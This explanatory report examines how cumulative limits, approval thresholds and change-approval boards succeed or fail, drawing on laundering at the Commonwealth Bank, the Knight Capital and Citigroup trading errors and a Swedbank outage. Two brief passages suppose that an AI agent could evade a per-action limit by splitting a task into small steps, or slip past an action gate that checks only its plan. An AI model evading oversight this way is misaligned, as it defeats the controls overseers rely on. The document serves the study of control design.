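If each transaction is capped at *T*, a customer can move *nT* in *n* transactions. A daily limit of *C* on each account's total prevents this above *C*, but someone with *k* accounts can move *kC* a day. The limit resets each day, so over *d* days they can move up to *dkC*.

Suppose a launderer has $500,000 in cash, and his bank limits each deposit to $10,000 and each account to $20,000 in deposits a day. The amount he can deposit in a day then depends on how many accounts he has and how many of them the bank recognizes as his.

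| Limits and accounts | Most he can deposit in a day |
|---|---|
| $10,000 per deposit only, 50 deposits | $500,000 |
| Daily limit added, one account | $20,000 |
| Daily limit added, 25 accounts | $500,000 |
| Daily limit added, 25 accounts, of which the bank links 20 and applies one limit to them | $120,000 |

With the 20 accounts linked, the launderer has six limits of $20,000, one shared by those accounts and five separate. Europe's cumulative limits on payments without strong authentication have the same weakness when a thief holds many cards. An AI agent could similarly get past a limit on single actions by dividing a task into small steps.

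A deposit limit's effect depends on whether it applies per card or per account. The Commonwealth Bank's first limit, in November 2017, allowed deposits of A$20,000 a day per card to personal accounts. Depositors could get around it by using several cards or a card from another bank, which had no limit. In April 2018 the bank switched to a limit of A$10,000 a day per account. It exempted some businesses, such as shops whose staff would be in danger if they kept the day's takings overnight.

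In the first half of 2015 the syndicate put A$14.33 million into 16 accounts, an average of about A$4,950 per account per day. That is about half the later limit, so even the second version would have let the whole sum through if the syndicate had spread it evenly. According to the agreed facts, earlier limits would have "disrupted" the laundering. That seems right, because the syndicate would have had to hold cash back on busy days or open more accounts in false names, and each new account would have given the bank another chance to catch it.

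### Linking accounts, and the cost in false alarms

To apply one limit to several accounts, the bank has to work out that they belong together. Names didn't help, because 29 of the syndicate's 30 accounts were in false names. But the bank reported in April 2015 that most of the 16 accounts had been opened electronically under the same branch code, with the driver's licence card number entered in place of the licence number. The destination of the money was a better clue. According to AUSTRAC, two overseas accounts received about 98% of what the 16 accounts sent to Hong Kong in that half-year. A cumulative limit on each overseas recipient would have caught this even if nobody knew who owned the Australian accounts. It would also have caught payments to universities and other recipients that many customers have good reason to pay, so the bank would have needed a list of exceptions.

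Looser rules for linking accounts catch more launderers but also flag more innocent customers. Suppose a bank has a million accounts, of which launderers control 200. A strict rule, which requires two accounts to share both a phone number and a recipient, finds 80% of the launderers' accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. Staff then review about 1,160 accounts, of which launderers control 160. A looser rule, which requires only a shared address, finds 95% but wrongly flags 1%, because families and housemates share addresses. Staff then review almost 10,200 accounts, of which launderers control 190. Finding the 30 extra accounts takes about 9,000 more reviews, or 300 for each. If a review takes half an hour, staff spend 150 hours for each extra account they find.

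These rates are invented, but the bank's own records show that the workload is real. From 2012 to 2017 its staff handled about 234,000 alerts and filed just over 44,000 suspicious matter reports, roughly one for every five alerts. The other alerts weren't necessarily false, since the bank admitted failing to report some suspicious activity. The bank could use a loose rule in a less burdensome way by holding overseas transfers from newly linked accounts for a day and asking for an explanation. This would annoy some families but would not accuse them of anything.

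### Bunching below approval thresholds

When people split or shrink operations to avoid a check, the records contain too many amounts just below the threshold and too few just above it, a pattern economists call bunching. In *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* (2017), Palguta and Pertold studied a Czech reform that let officials choose which firms could bid for public contracts below certain values. They compared contract values before and after the reform and found bunching just below the new thresholds. They also linked this manipulation to a threefold increase in the probability that a contract went to a firm whose owners could stay anonymous.

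The comparison over time is the study's main strength. If officials just liked round numbers, or if many projects happened to cost that much, contracts should have bunched at the same values before the reform. The finding about anonymous owners suggests favouritism, but it does not prove that any particular contract was corrupt.

An amount just below a threshold can have many innocent explanations. An official may trim a project to avoid months of paperwork, or a supplier may cut its price to get a quick decision. Either way, the buyer pays less. A shop may take in about $9,000 on a normal day, or have insurance that covers only $10,000 of cash on the premises. Some people know about the reports but have nothing to hide. In *Law Lets I.R.S. Seize Accounts on Suspicion, No Crime Required*, the New York Times reported in 2014 that the government had seized almost $33,000 from Carole Hinders,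 an Iowa restaurant owner, because of her small cash deposits. She said her mother had advised her to keep them under $10,000 to save the bank paperwork. The government later gave up its claim to the money.

A firm that finds many payments just below its approval limit should therefore look at what the payments have in common before it suspects anyone. Three $9,500 invoices from one supplier in one week for parts of the same job are much stronger evidence of splitting than three from different suppliers.

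### Thieves who raised the limit

Splitting deposits leaves the limit in place, but in two thefts in 2012 and 2013, intruders changed the limits themselves. According to American prosecutors, who announced charges in May 2013, hackers broke into companies that processed prepaid debit cards for two banks in the Middle East. They raised the balances and withdrawal limits on a few accounts and sent the card data to accomplices around the world, who copied it onto blank cards.

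In December 2012 the accomplices withdrew about $5 million from cash machines in some 20 countries. In February 2013 they took about $40 million in roughly ten hours, in 36,000 withdrawals across 24 countries. These withdrawals averaged about $1,100 each, so no single one needed to look unusual. A working cumulative limit would have stopped each card after the first few withdrawals.

A limit protects an account only if changing the limit is also controlled. Raising a limit, like the change of address that the bank clerk in Hastings made, moves no money, so it is easy to class as routine. A bank can require a second person to approve any increase and can delay the increase for a day. But intruders who control the processor's system may be able to forge the approval or skip the delay. The bank that issued the cards should therefore keep its own cap on total withdrawals, on a system that the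 processor's administrators cannot alter. It should also keep its own record of the amount customers loaded onto each card, so that it can stop withdrawals from a $500 card at $500, whatever balance the processor reports.

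## Knight Capital and Citigroup: automatic limits on trading orders

Since 2011, American law has required stockbrokers to cap their own and their customers' trading. Trading software can send more than a thousand orders a second, too many for people to approve one by one, so the limits have to work automatically. Knight Capital, an American broker, had several automatic checks when faulty software cost it more than $460 million in August 2012. Citigroup's London trading company had more automatic checks than Knight when it sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake in May 2022.

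### The market access rule

Some brokers used to let customers such as hedge funds send orders to an exchange under the broker's identification code, bypassing the broker's computers. Traders called this "naked" access when nobody checked the orders before they reached the exchange. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which ended the practice, illustrates the danger with a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, the program sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

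Under the new rule, Rule 15c3-5, a broker must check orders before they reach the market. Its systems must refuse any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset total credit or capital limit. For example, if a fund has used $48 million of a $50 million limit, the software should refuse its next order for $5 million. The broker must also block orders that look like mistakes because their price or size is out of range or they repeat earlier orders.

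The broker must have "direct and exclusive" control over these safeguards. It can't rely on a customer's assurance that the customer checks its own orders, although it may assign some checks to another registered broker that knows the final customer better. At least once a year, the broker must review whether the safeguards work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

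The SEC's rule requires "appropriate" thresholds and "reasonably designed" controls but, unlike Europe's payment law, does not set the amounts. This flexibility makes sense because a broker that handles pension funds needs different limits from one that serves day traders. But it also allows a firm to have every required type of limit and set them all too high.

### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

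Knight Capital accounted for about 10% of trading in shares listed in the United States. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains what went wrong; Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings. The trouble began in SMARS, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, SMARS might send ten orders for 100 and stop once it had bought all 1,000.

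SMARS still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had used a counter to detect when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it. In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that handled small investors' orders, and reused the switch that had turned on Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and no colleague checked the installation.

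The exchange's program started on August 1. Seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth the switch turned on Power Peg, which kept sending orders without checking whether the customer's order was already filled. In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares.

Knight's own systems had produced a warning before the market opened at 9:30. From 8:01, they sent staff 97 automatic e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". The e-mails concerned other orders, meant for pre-market trading, but the missing code had caused these errors too. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

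Staff then tried to repair SMARS while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, so those servers began to run Power Peg as well. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. An automatic stop would have limited the damage without staff first having to find the cause.

Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it did not own. Investors who traded at the same time got better or worse prices than they otherwise would have. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading volume and the price moved by more than 10%.

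The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty that October, in its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had lost, so other brokers had much more reason to fear a similar accident than a similar fine.

### Checks before the router and none after it

Knight checked orders for errors before they reached SMARS, in its customer interface, its order management system and its system for matching customers' orders internally. The 212 customer orders were genuine and of ordinary size, so they passed these checks. SMARS then multiplied them, and Knight had no adequate check between SMARS and the exchanges. Knight capped how far an order's price could be from the market price, but the cap did not cover these 212 orders and would not have caught a correctly priced order sent thousands of times.

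The SEC suggests comparing the orders that leave SMARS with those that enter it. If a customer asks for 1,000 shares, the shares already bought plus those still on order should never exceed 1,000. This check doesn't depend on anyone choosing the right size limit. Another part of Knight's order system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not pass this on to SMARS. A similar comparison of money received with money about to leave would have caught Citibank's Revlon payment.

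An action gate for an AI agent could have the same gap if it approved the agent's plan but did not check the individual commands the agent then issued.

Knight also had a $2 million limit on its 33 Account, which held trades that the firm could not match to a customer's order, but it had not connected this limit to anything that could stop orders. If the unwanted positions built up evenly, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic block would have acted almost at once. Even a limit of $100 million would have stopped the trading in less than a minute.

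Knight relied on people to watch a screen. Senior staff saw positions building up in the account when the market opened, but the monitoring program did not display the limits or raise an alarm, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy. Because the account held trades from several sources, staff could not quickly identify the source of the new ones. Knight already had an automatic shutdown that stopped trading when losses passed a limit, but it covered only some strategies of one trading group.

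The yearly certification did not expose the gap. Knight's compliance staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without asking what would happen if SMARS failed. Eight senior employees, who all believed that Knight complied with the rule, signed reports to the chief executive. He then certified that Knight had "processes" to comply, when he should have certified that its controls complied. The SEC treated this drafting error as a violation, but correct wording would not have protected the firm, because all nine signers relied on the same incomplete review.

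Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in live trading. The firm fixed that fault but did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On the morning of May 2, 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London trading company wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset some of the risk from a client's order. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) investigated what followed. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) trace the order almost minute by minute.

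The trader wanted to sell a basket, a group of orders for different shares sent together. A tool for building baskets was unavailable, so the trader entered the order directly into PTE, the desk's order system. PTE accepted the basket's size either in dollars or in units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units, each worth about $7,684. This created a basket of 349 orders in 13 countries, worth about $444 billion in total.

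The trader did check the size, but in a field that was not working. The field was supposed to show the number of units multiplied by the index's price at the previous close. Because the price feed was down, the software used −1 as the price, and the field showed −58,000,000. That looked right to the trader, who expected to sell $58 million. If PTE had left the field blank when it had no price, the trader would probably have looked at one of the other fields on the screen, which showed the correct total.

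### How $444 billion became $1.4 billion

PTE sent baskets to CitiSmart, a program that carried out the trades. Both programs had controls, and the FCA reports how many orders each stopped.

| Stage | Orders stopped | Value stopped | Orders left | Value left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered in PTE | | | 349 | $444 billion |
| PTE's hard blocks cancel orders | 58 | $248 billion | 291 | $196 billion |
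| CitiSmart refuses orders | 7 | $7 billion | 284 | $189 billion |
| CitiSmart suspends orders during trading | 242 | $163 billion | 42 | $24.6 billion |

In its press summary, the FCA says that Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion, which combines the $248 billion that PTE cancelled with the $7 billion that CitiSmart refused. CitiSmart refused those seven orders because data was missing and some markets were closed for the holiday, not because of their size. The $248 billion, 56% of the basket, is therefore the better measure of what the hard blocks achieved. The figures in the last row are about $1.4 billion lower than subtraction would give, and this difference happens to equal the amount sold.

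Most of the remaining $189 billion did not reach the market because CitiSmart was spreading the sales over the day, in line with normal trading volume. Traders use this method to get a better price, but it also gave people time to notice the mistake. When the trader cancelled the basket after about 14 minutes of selling, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, which was 0.3% of the basket but 24 times what the trader had meant to sell. An index of European shares outside Britain fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes, although the FCA says only that the fall "coincided" with the sales. Citigroup lost $48 million.

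The hard blocks probably prevented substantial sales. If the 58 cancelled orders had sold at the same rate as the rest, relative to their size, Citigroup would have sold about $3.2 billion. This estimate is rough because CitiSmart might have suspended the larger orders sooner.

PTE could have stopped the whole basket with the limits it already had. It cancelled the 58 orders that exceeded a hard limit and let the trader continue with the other 291, which were probably wrong too because they came from the same entry. Those remaining orders did not make up a basket that anyone would have wanted. If PTE had held the entire basket until the trader corrected it, the erroneous orders would never have reached CitiSmart. This rule would also have held up genuine baskets with one oversized order, but only for a little longer.

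Citigroup had lost money before when only part of a trade was stopped. In May 2018 a client wanted it to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, to move a holding from another bank. An exchange rejected both orders because each was above its €20 million limit. Staff split the purchase into two smaller orders and sent one in time, but they did not see that the exchange had also rejected the sale until the closing auction was over. Buying 2 million shares with no matching sale moved the closing price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

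### 711 warnings at once

Before PTE sent the basket to CitiSmart, it displayed a pop-up with 711 warnings. The PRA counted 65 from hard blocks, which leaves 646 soft warnings. The window fitted only 18 lines, so the trader would have needed 40 screens to read them all. The trader could select "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all" without scrolling, and chose to override.

PTE also had a soft block for any basket with a total value above $100 million. This should have been the most useful warning, but it was at the bottom of the list, and instead of the total it read, "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found." ("Wave notional" is the basket's total value.) The failed data feed had therefore disabled both this warning and the field the trader checked.

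Both regulators criticized the pop-up's design, but a clearer screen did not stop the trader either. After the trader dismissed the 711 warnings, PTE showed a "Final Trade Confirmation" with the number of orders and their total value, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". Someone who has just checked the size and dismissed one box may well dismiss the next without reading it. PTE could have required the trader to type the intended dollar total and compared it with its own figure. Typing the total takes a few seconds and is much harder to do without thinking than clicking "OK".

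Citigroup's traders had reason to take these pop-ups lightly. In November 2020 another trader closed a warning about price limits and sent the orders anyway. The warning was justified because a software update had applied the wrong limits to the basket. The firm had a minor loss. According to the PRA, the trader indicated that the pop-up often appeared because of problems with market data and price limits.

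Internal reviews that year also found that managers of the cash equities business did not monitor how often traders overrode soft blocks. If traders override nearly every warning of one kind and the orders turn out to be fine, the threshold for that warning is probably too low. Raising it would make the remaining warnings easier to notice.

### Missing limits and limits set too high

The London version of PTE had hard blocks on each order in the basket, at $2 billion or 200 million shares, but none on the basket's total value. Citigroup's New York desk had had a hard block on total value since May 2013, which stood at $4 billion in 2022, but nobody had added it in London. London also had a hard block on orders above 95% of a stock's average daily trading volume, but it applied only to orders that bypassed CitiSmart's algorithms. The FCA concluded that either the total-value block or the volume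 block would have cancelled the whole basket if it had applied.

A limit on each order has the same weakness as the A$10,000 reporting threshold at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, except that nobody was trying to evade the order limit. A basket automatically divides a large sum into hundreds of orders, so with a limit of $2 billion each, 349 orders can total almost $700 billion. Citigroup lowered the limit to $250 million within days, but 349 orders could still total $87 billion. The $4 billion limit on the total, which London introduced on May 13, was the more important change.

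Even a $4 billion limit leaves room for large mistakes. If a trader wanted to sell $500,000 of the same index and typed the figure into the wrong box, the basket would be worth about $3.8 billion and would stay under the limit. A much lower limit would stop genuine trades, since the client's order that morning had already created an exposure of more than $1 billion. Citigroup could instead add a middle tier between the soft block at $100 million, which a trader alone could override, and the hard block at $4 billion, which nobody on the desk could override. For example, it could require a colleague to release any basket above $500 million. The colleague would need to see the total from a reliable source, not from the field that showed −58,000,000.

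Limits can also become outdated. CitiSmart suspended trading in a stock if its price had moved too far since the order arrived. The threshold was 5% until March 2020, when staff raised it to 15% because the pandemic had made prices volatile. The increase was reasonable then, since a 5% threshold would probably have interrupted many genuine orders, but nobody reviewed it for more than two years. On May 2, 2022, the 15% threshold suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. The PRA believes that a 5% threshold would have significantly reduced the amount sold. If the increase had come with an expiry date, the threshold would have returned to 5% unless someone justified keeping it higher.

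Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders at another Citigroup desk made about 985 changes to the maximum size limit in CitiQuote, a system that quotes prices to clients, without the approval the firm required. They did not know they needed it. Only 31 of the changes raised the limit, but a single large increase can be enough to make a limit useless.

Citigroup also switched off some checks by accident. In January 2021, the business asked technology staff to disable checks in its final order router that duplicated those in CitiSmart. Because of a software bug, this also disabled the router's check for repeated orders. That May, the router sent more than a million orders for one client's trade, at about 600 a second, and the exchange noticed before Citigroup did. Citigroup's monitoring staff missed the problem because they relied on alerts from the disabled check. As at Knight nine years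 earlier, a router repeated one customer's order, and no working check stopped the repeated orders from reaching the exchange.

Citigroup tested its controls one system at a time and did not send a test order through PTE, CitiSmart and the router in sequence. Doing so with a basket that was far too large would have shown that the London controls stopped only part of the basket.

### Why the trader noticed first

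The team that normally watched CitiSmart's alerts for Citigroup's own traders was on leave that morning. At 8:48, a few minutes before the trader entered the basket, it had handed over to a desk that usually monitored clients' orders. Within six seconds, that desk received 284 alerts about orders above $25 million, all linked to the same trader, and did not pass them on. As share prices fell, its staff telephoned other trading desks and read the news to find out why.

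A separate team watched for signs of disorderly markets, but its software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team e-mailed the second desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket. When nobody answered, it waited four hours before following up.

The trader noticed the problem at 9:07 while checking whether a junior colleague had booked the client's trade correctly. The desk's risk system showed a negative exposure of $800 million, which was growing quickly, when it should have shown a positive exposure of $1.075 billion. The trader went back to PTE, found the error and, after several attempts, cancelled the basket at 9:10, about 15 minutes after entering it.

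The monitoring staff had only a list of large orders and didn't know what they were for. They could have forwarded the alerts to the trader, who knew what the exposure should have been and could have told them at once that the orders were wrong. CitiSmart suspended orders one at a time, and when the trader cancelled, it had suspended 242 of the 284 while the other 42 were still trading. A rule that automatically paused the whole basket once CitiSmart had suspended, say, a tenth of its orders might have stopped the selling earlier, without any action by the staff.

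### Fines, examinations and the effect of the rules

The FCA fined Citigroup's London company £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. The PRA's fine was its first enforcement action under its rules on algorithmic trading, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the PRA. The FCA calculated its fine from the revenue of the desks that used PTE since May 2013, when New York introduced the hard block that London lacked. The PRA considered the failures more serious because it had repeatedly warned the firm about its trading controls. In November 2020 the firm's auditors tested 31 controls on the London desk's line of business, only three of which were automated, and rated only 61% of the 31 effective.

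Measuring the overall effect of the American rule is harder. When the SEC adopted it in 2010, the agency could only predict that there would be fewer mistaken orders and cancelled trades. Knight's accident, about a year after the rule took effect, shows that a broker could still fail badly, but not how many accidents the rule prevented elsewhere. Counting the orders that brokers' systems reject would not measure this either, because the count would include legitimate orders that happened to exceed a limit. To separate those from real mistakes, researchers would need to know what the customer had intended in each case.

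The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, examines how firms apply the rule and reports common faults each year. *Market Access*, its page of findings for 2021, lists inappropriate capital limits for trading desks. Some firms had let a trading platform set the limits on their bond orders and were not sure what those limits were. *Market Access Rule*, the following year's page, again lists unreasonable limits and reliance on suppliers' tools that firms did not understand. Both pages also discuss restoring limits after temporary adjustments, which Citigroup failed to do after March 2020.

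These lists identify faults but don't count the firms that had them, so they can't show whether compliance is improving. But firms evidently still have trouble setting the limits. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026*, which summarizes the latest findings, reports that firms set unreasonable pre-trade limits and did not document why they considered them reasonable.

Unsupervised overrides also persist in other parts of the business. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) describes firms that let staff override the software that calculates fair bond prices. Some did not properly supervise the prices staff chose, and some kept no record of why an override was necessary.

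## Change-approval boards: the UK survey, Swedbank and CrowdStrike

Unlike trading orders, software changes usually need a person to judge their risk, and many firms send the ones they consider riskiest to a change advisory board. Critics say these boards slow firms down without making them safer. The critics' evidence comes largely from surveys of software teams and from a review by the FCA, the British financial regulator.

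### More than a million changes

The FCA collected figures on the changes that 23 banks, insurers and other financial firms made to their live systems in 2019. The numbers came from the firms' own records.

| Type of change | Number in 2019 | Share that caused an incident |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | Over 1 million | 1.6% |
| Major changes | Nearly 68,000 | 3.8% |
| Emergency changes | Over 33,000 | 1.5% |

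The 1.6% is approximate. The FCA reports 13,767 incidents in its findings and nearly 20,000 in its description of the data, which would be 1.4% and 2% of a million changes. Customers noticed about 14% of the incidents, or about 80 a year at the average firm. Failed changes caused 7.4% of the incidents that customers noticed, but 24% of those that firms rated highly severe.

About 7% of changes were major, and these caused 2,600 incidents, or between 13% and 19% of all incidents, depending on which count is right. More than four in five incidents therefore came from changes that the firms had not classed as major. A board that stopped every bad major change would not have prevented most of the incidents, though it might have prevented the worst ones.

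Emergency changes were 3–5% of all changes but almost 20% at some firms. A firm with that many may be labelling changes as emergencies to avoid the normal queue, or its systems may break that often. The FCA found that firms with more legacy technology (outdated systems still in use) tended to make more emergency changes and to have more of them fail, which supports the second explanation.

Emergency changes get a faster and lighter review, yet they caused slightly fewer incidents than other changes. This doesn't show that review is useless. The FCA points out that when an emergency fix goes wrong, staff already have an incident open for the original problem and may not record a new one. The people making the fix may also be more careful than usual.

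### What a 90% approval rate can show

The boards in the FCA's study approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some boards rejected none all year. The FCA said this raised questions about the boards' effectiveness and suggested that many act more as "flight control", presumably scheduling changes so that they don't collide. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* goes further and concludes from the figures that the boards were largely ineffective as a control.

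The approval rate can't support that conclusion. If 4% of major changes would fail, a perfect board would reject those and approve the other 96%. A board that approved only half would be much worse, because it would block hundreds of good changes to stop a few bad ones.

Knowing that 3.8% of major changes caused incidents doesn't help much either, because that is the rate after the boards had screened the changes. Suppose teams propose 1,000 major changes and the board approves 92% of them. The table compares a board that rejects only changes that would have failed with one that rejects changes at random.

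| | Rejects only bad changes | Rejects at random |
|---|---|---|
| Changes rejected | 80 | 80 |
| Rejected changes that would have failed | 80 | 3 |
| Changes approved | 920 | 920 |
| Approved changes that fail | 35 | 35 |
| Share of all bad changes caught | 70% | 8% |

An outsider would see the same approval and failure rates at both boards, although one catches most bad changes and the other catches almost none.

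The boards that rejected nothing are harder to defend. The average firm in the sample made about 3,000 major changes that year. If 4% of those were bad, a perfect board would have rejected about 120. A small firm with 50 major changes might have had no bad ones, but a large firm is unlikely to have had none.

These boards may still have done some good without rejecting anything. A board can send a change back for more testing and approve it a week later, and the records may show only the approval. Teams that expect hard questions may also drop weak proposals or write a better recovery plan before the meeting.

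Major changes go wrong more than twice as often as others, but this also doesn't show that boards fail, because firms send these changes to a board when they are already risky. People at the FCA's workshops attributed the higher failure rate to the changes' complexity and the difficulty of breaking them into smaller parts. Similarly, strongly authenticated credit transfers in Europe had a higher fraud rate than exempted ones because the exemptions went to lower-risk transfers.

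A firm could test its own board with little effort by having members write down, before each decision, how likely they think the change is to fail. If changes rated at 10% failed far more often than those rated at 1%, the board would be adding information, even if it approved all of them. The firm could also count how often the board altered a change's timing, testing or recovery plan.

### Surveys of software teams

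The best-known research on change-approval boards comes from DORA, a group now at Google Cloud that surveys people who build and run software. DORA promotes DevOps, in which developers and operations staff work closely together and automate many of the steps between writing code and running it.

The finding about boards first appeared in Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report*, which drew on more than 9,200 responses. Some of its researchers also worked on DORA's later reports. Teams that needed outside approval, for example from a board, performed worse than teams whose members reviewed each other's work. Outside approval had a "negligible" effect on reducing failed changes.

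But Puppet Labs measured performance by how often teams released software, how quickly a change reached users and how fast teams recovered from failures. The first two measure speed, which a weekly meeting is bound to reduce. The researchers left out the failure rate of changes because it did not correlate with the other measures. It also did not correlate strongly with any specific practice, including automated testing. The survey's failure rate may therefore have been too crude to show the benefit of any practice, including boards.

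Forsgren, Humble and Kim reported in their 2018 book *Accelerate* that outside approval correlated with slower releases and slower recovery, but not with the share of changes that failed. They called such approval "worse than having no change approval process at all". The 2014 report had found no effect on recovery times. Yates writes in *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work* that the book used survey data from 2014 to 2017.

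DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* repeated the test with almost 1,000 respondents. Those whose firms had a formal outside approval process were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest-performing group, which made up 12% of the sample. Again, DORA found no evidence that the process was associated with fewer failures.

The survey could hardly have detected such an effect at a typical bank. Respondents estimated their own failure rate by choosing a band, and the lowest band was 0–15%. Both of the FCA's rates, 1.6% and 3.8%, fall in that band, so a board could have more than halved failures without changing a respondent's answer. The typical team in each of DORA's three better groups chose 0–15%, and the typical team in the lowest group chose 46–60%. The survey could therefore separate teams with high failure rates from teams with low ones, but it could not rank teams within the lowest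 band.

DORA advertised the survey through mailing lists and social media and asked people to pass it on, and it acknowledges that this probably reached mostly people familiar with DevOps. Everyone answered at one point in time, so the results can't show whether the boards or the poor performance came first. DORA says that firms often respond to failed releases by adding approvals, which would make boards more common at firms with many failures even if the boards helped.

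DORA's explanation of how boards could do harm is more convincing than its failure figures. If approval takes a week, teams save up their changes and release them together. Suppose each change has a 2% chance of causing an incident. A batch of ten then has an 18% chance of containing at least one bad change. Batching doesn't increase the number of bad changes, but when something breaks, staff have ten changes to check instead of one, and changes released together may also interfere with each other. DORA found this pattern in its survey, and the FCA, using firms' records, also found that firms with smaller, more frequent releases had fewer problems. These firms also tended to have newer technology, which may explain part of the difference.

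### Approval for high-risk changes only

The research in *Accelerate* compared four arrangements, according to *Management Practices for Software*, a reader's notes on the book: outside approval for every change, approval for high-risk changes only, peer review, and no approval. Outside approval for every change was associated with worse performance, while peer review or no approval was associated with better performance. Approval for high-risk changes only, the arrangement most relevant to tiered authorization, "was not correlated with software delivery performance", according to a passage from the book quoted in mattorb's *Book thoughts and notes*.

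So the book's strongest criticism applies to boards that review every change. It found no clear harm or benefit from tiered approval. Performance again largely meant speed and recovery, so the result doesn't show whether reviewing only the risky changes made them fail less often.

The 2019 survey complicated this finding. It covered outside approval "for significant changes", which sounds like a tiered process, and found that such approval was associated with poor performance. The two results may differ because the wording or the respondents changed, or because the 2019 survey combined several questions into one measure of a "heavyweight" process. In its current guidance, which still relies on the 2019 results, DORA lists "treating all changes equally" as a common mistake and recommends detecting high-risk changes early so that they get additional scrutiny. DORA therefore supports tiering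 but thinks that peers and automated tests should do most of the checking.

Most teams already tier their change approvals by risk, according to an undated survey in LaunchDarkly's *Release Assurance*. About 40% of respondents needed manual approval only for some high-risk changes, and another 37% needed it for most changes but not low-risk ones. 12% needed it for every change and 10% for none. LaunchDarkly sells software-release tools, so its respondents' firms may be more automated than average.

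Puppet's *2020 State of DevOps Report*, a separate survey, also links effective change management to automation and less manual approval, but Puppet sells automation. Forrester's *The New Change Management* notes that people may cite the *Accelerate* research as "disproving" change management. The research doesn't support so broad a conclusion. It gives good reason to avoid a weekly meeting about every small change, but little evidence about whether a bank should review the replacement of its payment system.

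### What a board can add

Peer reviewers usually know the code better than a board does. Yates, whose article appeared on the site of a company that sells deployment software, describes board meetings in which members work through a long list of changes, asking whether each one will cause downtime and whether there is a plan to reverse it. He considers this a rubber stamp. But a good plan for reversing a change may matter more than anything else the board could learn in five minutes.

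A board can also spot problems that involve several teams. Firms told the FCA that the most consistent risk factor in high-risk projects was dependence on other projects. A programmer who reviews a colleague's code may find a mistake in a formula but not know that the network team plans to restart the same servers that night. Colleagues on one team may share a wrong belief about how a system works, as the three people who approved Citibank's Revlon payment did. An outsider who asks a naive question and understands the answer might expose the mistake.

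The FCA's strongest evidence for formal oversight is that firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for over a year had proportionally fewer incidents from changes than firms with newer ones. Arrangements may well improve with practice. But firms often rewrite their rules soon after a bad failure, so new arrangements could be a result of incidents rather than a cause. With 23 firms, the FCA could not easily separate these two explanations. Governance also covers much more than the change-approval board.

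Yates would keep boards for the riskiest changes. A team could skip board review for other changes if they passed automated tests and peer review and were deployed through an automated system, and if the team's recent failures were within an agreed allowance. This resembles the European rule that lets payment providers with little fraud skip strong authentication more often.

### Swedbank, April 2022

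A change-approval board can only review the changes that reach it. On April 28, 2022, staff at Swedbank, which has about four million private customers in Sweden, changed one of the bank's most important systems without telling the board. The Swedish regulator, Finansinspektionen, describes what followed in its decision on the case, *Remark and administrative fine* (2023).

The bank needed the change to comply with EU sanctions announced that February, which required it to report certain information by May 27. An outside supplier had built the system, which supported 49 important services, including online and mobile banking. The supplier had earlier expressed at least some uncertainty about the planned change, but the bank did not tell it that the work was going ahead. While adapting the system, someone manually set its parameters wrongly.

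Swedbank's rules required a formal request, a specification, a risk assessment, a recovery plan and formal approval for the change. The change advisory board also had to approve it because staff were making it outside the bank's regular maintenance window. None of this happened, and the employees involved assessed the change, decided on it and carried it out themselves.

The error stopped about 1.7 million deposits to 1.1 million accounts, and almost 960,000 customers saw balances that were too low. About 160,000 could not make payments. Calls overloaded the bank's telephone lines. Early on April 30, the bank confirmed that the balances were correct again, but the repair had delayed 2.1 million payments through Bankgirot, a Swedish payment system, and doubled some customers' cash deposits. Some of these customers spent the extra money and were overdrawn when the bank corrected the entries.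 The bank considered the technical faults fixed on May 4 and the crisis over on May 11.

The board might not have caught the error. Its members might never have looked at the parameters, and they might not have recognized the wrong value if they had. But the board's duties included checking whether the timing was suitable, particularly in relation to salary payments, and staff made the change when most Swedes receive their pay and settle many of their bills. The reporting deadline was still four weeks away, so the board could probably have moved the change to a quieter day. It would also have asked for a recovery plan. Swedbank said that ignoring the process had probably slowed its analysis of the incident and made the effects worse.

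In Swedbank's case, the "flight control" that the FCA mentioned as a lesser role could have provided most of the benefit. If a board had approved the change but moved it by a week and insisted on a recovery plan, its decision would have counted as one more approval in the FCA's figures. In fact, nobody submitted Swedbank's change for approval, so it would not have been counted in the approval rate.

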